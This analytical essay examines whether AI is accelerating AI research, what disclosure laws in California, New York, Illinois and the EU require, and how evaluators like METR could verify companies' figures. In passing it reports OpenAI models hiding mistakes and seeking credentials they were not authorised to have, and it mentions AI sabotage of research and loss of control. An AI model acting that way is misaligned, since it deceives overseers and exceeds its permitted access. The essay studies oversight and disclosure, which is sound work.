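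Forethought replies to such arguments by distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the method behind AlphaZero mastered both games. AI researchers could develop an efficient learning method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and keep the versions that transfer. AI might then need only a little real-world data to learn a job. If a thousand people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each. Firms might refuse to share such data, but Forethought expects competition and high payments to persuade most of them. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

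The distinction answers part of Reed's case, since a learning method can transfer even when the skills don't, but AI would still need feedback. Four months of recordings might teach AI to process insurance claims, but they can't show whether a ten-year business plan succeeded. Reed also doubts that AI could identify the best learning method without varied real problems to test it on. Forethought replies that companies will have some real tasks and can measure transfer directly, whereas evolution produced human learning without aiming at modern jobs.

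Data could also limit the loop itself. Reed told Transformer that AI research involves many skills that take real experience, such as running huge computing clusters. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, said a shortage of human experts holds back that work. Forethought agrees that such shortages might significantly delay the automation of research. It also expects two slowdowns afterwards. AI can no longer improve by copying human experts once it surpasses them, and it won't have millions of human-written pages explaining the new methods it invents.

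Forethought thinks these handicaps would slow the loop without stopping it from accelerating. Even if every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. In the growth law, such a handicap lowers θ and leaves λ/β unchanged, but only if it stays constant. In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by about 12% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. Nobody has measured whether the handicap would grow. Forethought is more worried about compute. If holding training compute constant halved the pace of algorithmic progress, r would halve, which Forethought says could "very plausibly" block the explosion.

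Reed and Forethought could each be partly right. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, and they think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. A company's efficiency records could then show a software-only singularity while most other work changed slowly.

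Companies hold some evidence on this dispute, because they can test whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Reed takes it as a bad sign that they haven't published convincing examples of such improvement. The rest would have to come from hospitals, factories and other places where people use AI, and some of it doesn't exist yet.

### Which questions the records would answer

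| Question | With every company's records |
|---|---|
| How fast do staff, experiment compute and spending on AI researchers grow? | Settled |
| Did an acceleration coincide with faster growth in chips? | Settled |
| How fast does software improve? | Narrowed, and settled only for an agreed measure |
| What is r with today's mix of people, AI and chips? | Narrowed, and much further by trials that vary labour or compute several-fold |
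| Do discoveries on small models carry over to large ones? | Narrowed, if companies also test ideas that failed |
| What could AI researchers achieve without people? | Out of reach until a company tries it |
| How hard will later improvements be to find? | Out of reach, apart from ceilings on known components |
| Will gains extend to work outside AI research? | Mostly out of reach, because other organisations hold the evidence or nobody has produced it |

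Several forecasts could still fail on just the questions that the data would settle or narrow. If r were 0.3 under present conditions, anyone expecting an explosion soon would have to explain what would soon raise it more than threefold. If r were 2, those who expect the loop to fade early would have to explain what would soon lower it. A value near 1, where many of the published estimates lie, would do little to resolve the disagreement.

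## What must companies disclose now, and to whom?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to report on the risks of their models, including models they use only in-house. The European Union has a broader law with some similar duties. None of these laws requires a company to report how quickly its software is improving or how much of its research is done by AI. Some of the required documents could contain such figures, but most of those documents go to officials who must keep them confidential.

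### California's quarterly summaries

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the oldest of the three state laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law's main duties apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, such a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models.

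The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Faster research does not in itself meet this definition. If a company found that AI had doubled its pace of progress, it would have to mention this only if its risk assessment relied on it, for instance because safety staff no longer had time to test each model before researchers began using it. Even then, the company could report its conclusion without the figures, because the law doesn't prescribe what a summary contains.

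Few people will read the summaries. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The law lets officials share safety incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. The office's annual report, which starts in 2027, covers only incidents.

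The public gets two other documents. One is a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The company must review it every year. The other is a transparency report for each new model, with summaries of the risk assessments. That report is due only when the company makes the model available to others, so the unreleased models behind METR's case for a lasting acceleration at Anthropic would not need one while they stayed internal.

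Companies may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Acceleration data could probably be redacted. NDTV reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish called the details of what is driving the company's speedup "commercially sensitive".

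SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. This prohibition would rarely settle a dispute about acceleration. For example, METR objected to Anthropic's public "less than 2" because the private estimates were so close to 2, but a company in that position could reply that its central estimate was below 2.

The 10^26 limit could also miss capable models trained with less compute. If software efficiency triples every year, a company could match a model trained at the limit with about 10^25 operations two years later. The law counts compute used to fine-tune a model later, but it does not mention compute used to train a larger model whose outputs the model learned from. A company whose automated researchers ran on a small distilled model might therefore not have to send the state a summary about them. California's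 Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition that sets this limit.

### What New York and Illinois change

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to send the same kind of summary to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 requires them to send it to the state's emergency management agency, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). All three laws exempt the summaries from public records requests.

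| Law | Who receives the summaries | Alternative to every three months | Who else may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Any reasonable schedule the company sets | No provision for sharing |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | A reasonable schedule, if the office agrees | Other government bodies, if the office chooses |
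| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Another reasonable schedule | No provision for sharing outside the agency and the attorney general, in the bill as engrossed |

Quarterly summaries are frequent enough for the early part of a software-only loop. In the earlier example with an r of 2, where the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the fifth takes three months. From then on, efficiency would at least double between summaries.

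New York's power to share the summaries could matter because a specialised agency could judge an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, while an emergency or financial office may have nobody who can. From 2028, the New York office must also publish annual findings for the governor and legislature. These may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, except trade secrets and other protected material. The office could therefore describe how far AI research had been automated across the industry, if companies had given it that information.

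The RAISE Act may also let the office request headcounts or compute budgets. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years with "all the information required by the office". The act lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and a company could argue that the office may not go far beyond those. The Illinois bill, as engrossed, has a similar disclosure clause for its own agency. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) shows that the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and can fine large developers $1,000 for each day they fail to file. Fines for other violations are up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Even for a company with only $500 million in revenue, the maximum first fine would be 0.2% of a year's revenue.

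Employees could reveal what the summaries leave out. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) explains that California protects certain staff who report to the attorney general or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. An employee who thought a company was concealing a dangerous acceleration might qualify, but probably not one who only thought its published figures were too low. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, while Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

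### Would an auditor see the figures?

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final act, lets the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The report must describe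 the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed, so readers might at least learn which internal records exist.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. Suppose the company promises in its framework to strengthen security once AI doubles its pace of research. An auditor would then need to know how the company measures that pace and what it found. Without such a promise, the auditor has no reason to ask for this information. An auditor could also confirm that a company had followed its procedure without deciding whether AI had sped up research by a factor of 1.4 or 1.9.

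California also considered requiring annual audits from 2030, in an earlier version of SB 53, but the legislature removed the requirement. In September 2026 the state instead passed two laws about auditors. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of them, SB 813, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessment in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The organisations' annual reports to the state cover their own methods, governance and funding, but not what they found at a company.

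The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers, and they must meet standards of independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They give their reports to the company they audited. Together the two laws could help create a profession with common methods, perhaps including a standard way to measure uplift, but they do not give auditors access to anyone's data.

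### Europe's documents and forecasts

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to collecting an input for the growth law. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document each model's design, training process, training compute and training time, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

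The AI Office could estimate how fast a company's software efficiency had grown if it had the training compute for a series of models and their scores on the same tests. It would not learn how much compute the company had used for experiments, or how many people and AI agents had done the research. It also has a weaker claim to information about models that never reach the EU market. Officials must protect trade secrets in the documents they obtain.

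The act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, published in 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities signatories should consider when looking for systemic risks. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers when they release it, and update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. The public gets at most a summary that omits commercially sensitive details.

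Under the chapter, signatories also define tiers of risk, estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached, and explain their assumptions. If a company defined one of its tiers by automated research, the AI Office would hold a dated forecast to compare with later events. Takeoff forecasters have seldom had such predictions from people with access to internal data. But a company could define its tiers by other dangers, and it need not estimate how fast progress would be after a model exceeds a tier.

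### What companies have promised

President Biden created a US federal reporting rule for large training runs by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Trump administration has since encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. The accord AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives outsiders no enforceable right to a company's records.

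AI companies commit to tracking automated research mainly in their own safety frameworks, and they do not all track the same thing. Anthropic's threshold is the twofold speedup described earlier. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set one of its highest thresholds at the point where AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. A company working at three times its old pace could be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's. State law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them choose which thresholds to include.

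Embedded evaluators would see much more than a regulator who receives a summary. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators access to its internal systems comparable to what its own risk teams have, Scripps News reported. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving evaluators the access of an employee. McCandlish said METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic had begun well before Anthropic's promise and was separate from it, though he called the work "a good illustration" of why evaluators are useful.

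An evaluator who stayed at the company could watch the growth rates change. If spending on AI agents jumped in one month and efficiency responded over the next six, the lag would help separate the exponents λ and β. METR was less able to do this because it saw only one period of records and had a deadline. Whether anyone else could use the result depends on what the evaluator is allowed to publish.

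The same data would be needed to enforce any agreement on the slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for in September. A company could appear to comply by delaying releases while its internal models improved as fast as before. McCandlish wrote that outsiders and policymakers find it difficult to get "a strong sense of what that rate is".

In September OpenAI voluntarily described six incidents from the previous six months in which its models behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, such as hiding mistakes or seeking credentials they weren't authorised to have. It also published a framework for reporting similar cases in future. The state laws probably wouldn't require companies to report most of these cases, because they cover deceptive behaviour only when it subverts the developer's controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Such reports help readers judge whether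 people control AI research, but they contain little about its speed.

### Do investors learn more?

Anthropic's planned stock market listing could be the biggest share offering ever, NDTV reported. Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish audited accounts, including their total spending on research and development, and they usually give their number of employees too. A prospectus can therefore replace some of outside researchers' guesses, such as headcounts from business databases and wages from job advertisements.

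The totals would be most useful if companies also published how they divide them. Cunningham and colleagues' method requires the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents that do research. Company accounts give total research spending, but accounting rules do not require companies to separate the cost of agents from the cost of experiments or final training runs. The rules also do not require companies to disclose how many of their employees do research.

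Securities law could still make statements about acceleration more reliable. A company that told investors AI had doubled the pace of its research could face lawsuits if the claim was materially misleading, and the damages could far exceed New York's maximum fine. But the company's lawyers might respond by removing the figure. Companies already describe automation in terms that are hard to disprove, and liability for what a prospectus says gives them another reason to do so.

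### What no rule obtains

The table compares the measurements that matter most for r with the nearest thing that existing rules produce.

| Measurement | Nearest existing disclosure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly efficiency gains | Training compute of models sold in the EU, available to the AI Office | Unreleased models, and a common test of capability |
| Research staff | Total employees in securities filings | How many do AI research |
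| Experiment compute | Total research spending in securities filings | The share spent on experiments |
| Spending on AI researchers | Total research spending in securities filings | The share spent on running agents |
| Progress of unreleased models | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Any duty to include scores or dates |
| Separate effects of labour and compute | None | A trial that varies one of them |

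The state laws and the EU act mostly collect companies' safety assessments, so they can't supply a measurement that no company has taken. None of these laws requires a company to give some teams less compute, withhold a new model from half its researchers or let AI run a project without people. Even with every document the laws produce, a regulator would lack the evidence to estimate σ.

They also don't require companies to measure anything the same way. One company may report the share of work that AI leads, another may report the hours its agents ran, and a third may report nothing about research. Even if these figures appeared in the quarterly summaries, an official could not add them up to find out whether the loop was sustaining itself across the industry.

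## What disclosure would let outsiders check, and at what cost?

METR published its conclusions about Anthropic, but readers can't check them against the evidence. In a text reprinted by uncutnews.ch, METR admits that its assessment falls short of what it calls evidence transparency, which would let the public judge the evidence, reconcile it with other evidence and draw its own conclusions. Mother Jones quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as wanting "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Several proposals would supply some of that evidence, but they differ in which figures companies would disclose and to whom.

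### Metrics, questions and a subpoena

The most detailed proposal comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, who list 14 metrics and rate how easily a company could collect each one and how sensitive it would be to share. These six bear most directly on the growth law:

| Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
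| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Growth of software efficiency |
| Number of AI researchers, by team and seniority | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Growth of human research labour |
| Split of compute between training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Moderate to high | High | Growth of experiment compute and AI labour |
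| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Weights on labour and compute |
| Trials comparing people, AI, and the two together | Moderate | Low to moderate | Uplift, and what AI can do alone |
| Software logs of how researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Automation share |

Most of the other metrics concern whether people can still oversee the research, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage it.

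The first four metrics would supply most of what an analyst needs to estimate total returns to research, but each is easy to misread on its own. Compute's share of spending rises when AI takes over researchers' work, but also when a company trains a bigger model or chips become more expensive. Data on how the company splits its compute would help distinguish these causes. A falling headcount could indicate automation, but automation may be happening even if headcount holds steady, because AI can make researchers more valuable as long as some of the work still needs them.

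METR took a different approach in October 2026 by publishing broad questions about the acceleration of AI research that it thinks the public needs to understand to judge the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Its assessment of Anthropic then reported how the company's evidence had changed METR's answers, including on the pace of capability progress. An evaluator can apply the same questions to companies that keep different records. But the answers depend on the evaluator's judgement, whereas anyone can compare two companies' figures if both use the same definition.

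Naam calls for a "race to the top" in which every AI company publishes the comparable figures people need to make their own evaluations, starting with data like OpenAI's monthly success rates on real research tasks. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI made a narrower request, calling on other companies to publish how the perplexity of their pretrained models has improved, and proposed the measure as a way to pace development.

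The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Zvi supports the idea and thinks Congress should want METR's full report and everything else the company knows on the subject. The full report would include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the reasoning behind its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic redacted most of that reasoning.

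A subpoena would produce one set of documents from one company, and METR has said that much of the hidden evidence is ambiguous. It would also target the company that had let evaluators in, so other companies might keep evaluators out or make sure less is written down. A permanent duty on every large developer would not punish a company for volunteering access.

### Who needs to see which figures?

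The public can check a trend without knowing how a company trains its models, but an evaluator may need the training logs to confirm that the trend is real.

| Who sees the data | What they see | Unknown it would reduce | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Delayed scores of internal models, and AI-use figures with shared definitions | Whether progress is accelerating, and where | The cause |
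| Regulators, in confidence | Research staff, compute splits and spending on AI researchers | Total returns to research | How easily labour replaces compute |
| Evaluators | Raw records, including failed experiments | Carry-over from small models to large ones | Anything no company has tried |
| The public, after a set date | Forecasts that companies registered in advance | How well companies can predict their own progress | Progress beyond the forecast period |
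| The public, as summary results | Outcomes of agreed experiments | Labour's weight, σ and uplift | Research without people |

Shared definitions matter most for measuring AI use, because Anthropic's automation share and OpenAI's agent hours can't be compared. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. If researchers at two companies moved from writing code to reviewing code written by AI, the software would record the same change at both. Employees might reasonably object to the surveillance, and the software would miss any thinking done away from the screen.

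A regulator could give outsiders useful information by dividing the growth rate of a company's efficiency by the growth rate of its research input and publishing only the ratio. The ratio would be 1 if both doubled in a year or if both rose tenfold, so rivals would learn little about either growth rate. Outsiders would have to trust the regulator's arithmetic, and the ratio would be misleading during a sudden surge in research.

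A company could register its forecasts with little extra work. The data that Anthropic shared with METR included forecasts of a future model's metrics, so Anthropic already makes them. It could give an evaluator a dated copy to publish once the model had been in use for some months. The forecasts would need to define their terms beforehand, as METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) did for a threefold acceleration of progress.

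Such forecasts would need about a year to be informative. Suppose a company's models have been gaining 29 points a year on its capability index, roughly Anthropic's recent pace. Over the next year, they would gain another 29 points if that pace continued, or about 42 if it doubled smoothly over the year. The gap between the two would be less than one point after three months, but by the end of the year it would be 13 points and easy to see.

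Companies could also agree to run the same experiment and publish only the result. For instance, each could measure how much more slowly its teams work with a tenth of the compute. Publishing that number would help outsiders to estimate labour's weight in research without revealing to rivals what the teams were working on.

### The case for redaction

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in the statement that ETV Bharat reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

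His argument is strongest for some of the records that forecasters would most like to see. An analyst needs records of a company's failures as well as its successes to learn whether discoveries on small models carry over to large ones, but a rival with the same records could avoid repeating those failures. If a software-only singularity is possible, publishing a method that helps to start one could be extremely dangerous, because less careful companies would learn it too and the disclosure couldn't be reversed.

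The argument against disclosure is weaker for growth rates, because knowing that a company's software became five times as efficient in a year doesn't tell a rival how to do the same. Chan and colleagues rate efficiency gains as only low to moderate in sensitivity, partly because leading companies may want to advertise them. Anthropic nevertheless removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

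But rivals can learn something even from growth rates. If a company's compute for reinforcement learning jumped in one quarter and its scores jumped in the next, rivals would know to look for improvements in reinforcement learning. That is a good reason to give a breakdown by training stage to regulators and evaluators but not to the public. Rivals can also infer from a high score alone that a better method exists, which gives them more reason to search for one.

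Delaying publication makes these hints less valuable, but the delayed figures will be further out of date if progress speeds up. In the earlier example with an r of 2, the fifth doubling of efficiency takes three months, so by the end of it, six-month-old figures would miss about 1.7 doublings. Delays should therefore apply only to the public. Evaluators could see current figures and have the right to publish a warning, without the underlying data, if growth passed an agreed rate.

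Who decides what is sensitive also matters. Anthropic made that decision for METR's November report, and METR did not review whether the company was right to leave non-public evidence out of its February risk report. An independent referee could read the full text and apply agreed categories, letting a company remove a training technique but not a growth rate. A few cases would stay unclear to outsiders, because METR found that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide.

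Sharing secrets with more people also creates more chances for a leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can reduce the risk by letting evaluators read raw records only on its premises and by sending regulators totals instead of the records themselves.

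### When a figure becomes a target

Once investors or regulators watch a figure, companies have a reason to manage it. OpenAI's proposal illustrates this problem. If an agreement limited how fast perplexity could improve, a company could hold back pretraining and put more effort into later training stages, which perplexity doesn't measure. The company's models could then keep getting better at research while it appeared to comply.

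A company might overstate automation to please shareholders or, as Chan and colleagues warn, understate it for fear of government intervention. It might also choose not to run a trial measuring uplift if a result above some level would trigger expensive security measures. A reporting duty would therefore have to require companies to take measurements on a fixed schedule, as well as disclose the results they already have.

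The best defence against manipulation is to collect several figures that are hard to manipulate at the same time. An outside body could keep a set of test tasks secret and replace some of them each quarter, while keeping enough old tasks to compare scores over time. A company that had tuned its models to the public benchmarks would do worse on the secret tasks. Evaluators could also compare reported spending on AI researchers with the compute logs. Neither check is perfect, and secret tests lose their value if a company sees the tasks while running them.

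Even if companies report honestly, their figures may come too late. Chan and colleagues point out that most of their metrics record automation that has already happened. If one remaining human task were holding back everything else, automating it might barely change the metrics but dramatically speed up progress.

### Evaluators who need an invitation

METR's access depends on the companies it evaluates. Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic given this dependence, and contrasts the arrangement with the independence required of bank examiners. Anthropic says six people from METR are getting much the same access to its offices and researchers as employees. OpenAI has made a similar arrangement with what Zvi's *AI #195* calls "somewhat embedded evaluators".

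METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, explains that METR needs strong working relationships with companies, so it let participants withdraw silently and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Some supporting details were removed without any note to readers. Silent withdrawal seriously weakens a public check, because readers can't tell a company that was never involved from one that left because it disliked the findings.

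Access is a bigger problem than money. METR says it is funded by donations, takes no payment from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to lose the free computing, but it could not assess a company's internal records unless the company gave it access.

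A legal right of access would stop companies from punishing criticism by withdrawing an invitation. A second team would also help, since METR's staff includes Ryan Greenblatt, who has published his own forecasts of AI progress. Readers would have more reason to believe METR's conclusion if a group that expected strong compute bottlenecks analysed the same records and agreed. If the groups disagreed, readers would at least learn how much the conclusion depended on judgement.

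Staffing these assessments may be harder than funding them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers. The Anthropic assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Doing the same at five companies every quarter would take about eleven people working full time. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, who also have other work.

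AI companies employ many people with the skills to check each other's figures. Zvi's *AI #189* mentions a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for helping AI companies inspect each other. Rivals have a strong motive to expose a false figure, but they would also gain the most from seeing the work behind a company's figures. Mutual inspection would therefore need a way to confirm a figure without revealing that work.

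### One company among several

Outsiders can learn little about other AI companies from one company's disclosures. Even Anthropic's own acceleration has to be interpreted by comparison with its rivals, because OpenAI's models had shown a similar acceleration a year earlier. METR (2025) planned to assess each company periodically and publish a combined assessment of the industry.

Combining companies' figures protects each company's data, but it can hide an acceleration at one of them. If one of five companies doubles its pace and the other four don't change, the average acceleration factor is only 1.2. Publishing the highest value next to the average would reveal the change without naming the company. Totals also give little protection when few companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

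Voluntary disclosure schemes leave out any company that declines, and national laws can't easily reach developers abroad. Outsiders would have to keep estimating those companies' progress from public models.

### A sample quarterly report

A one-page report could let outsiders recompute an acceleration without describing any research method. The invented example below covers two years, reaches the public after a three-month delay, and uses letters in place of the models' names. The Indian Express reports a precedent for hiding names: METR knew Anthropic's unreleased models only by codenames that differed from the company's internal ones.

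| Model | Month when most staff got access | Index score | Training compute | Experiment compute | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 107 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| C | 12 | 115 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| D | 18 | 128 | 5.2 | 6 | 1.8 |
| E | 24 | 143 | 9 | 12 | 2.25 |

The last three columns are given relative to the first row, so they show growth but not absolute amounts. The report would also give each model's pass rate on every benchmark in the index.

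A reader would start with the scores, which rise 15 points in the first year and 28 in the second, about 1.9 times as much. If each score has an independent standard error of one point, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 1.5 to 2.4. With errors of two points, it runs from 1.2 to 3.3, so the company would need to run enough tests to keep the errors small.

Training compute tripled in each year. If each doubling of compute adds 4.5 points, as on Epoch AI's index, larger training runs added about 7 points a year. Software then added about 8 points in the first year and 21 in the second, so software progress became about 2.7 times as fast.

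We can use the other columns to test two rival explanations for the acceleration, faster hiring and faster growth in experiment compute. The number of researchers grew by half each year, so hiring didn't speed up. Growth in experiment compute did, from 3x a year to 4x, which left the company with a third more compute at month 24 than on the old trend. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research and λ is 1, the extra compute would make software progress about 21% faster by the end of the second year, which is only a small part of the acceleration.

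An evaluator would have to vouch for the table. With access to the compute logs, they could confirm that the table includes every training run above an agreed size, so the company could not leave out a disappointing model. They could also check the dates, since moving model C by three months would change both slopes.

The result would still depend on how the index converts pass rates into points. Readers could use the benchmark results to try other scales, but they might get very different answers, as METR did at Anthropic. The scores also come from tasks that a computer can grade, so they provide little evidence of whether AI has become better at choosing what to study.

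The table also wouldn't show that AI caused the remaining acceleration, because a new training method or better data could produce the same numbers. The company could add its spending on AI researchers, but that would show only how much AI labour it used. Measuring what that labour achieved would require comparing teams with and without the newest models.

The loop's strength would also remain uncertain, because fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. To test that, Burtsev argues, an analyst would have to estimate both the feedback from AI to research and the growing difficulty of further progress over several generations of models. Eight quarterly reports might cover four or five generations. A regulator could combine the reports with the confidential figures on research spending to narrow the range for total returns. But the company would have been adding chips throughout,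 so the reports would cover no period in which software had to improve on a fixed stock of hardware.
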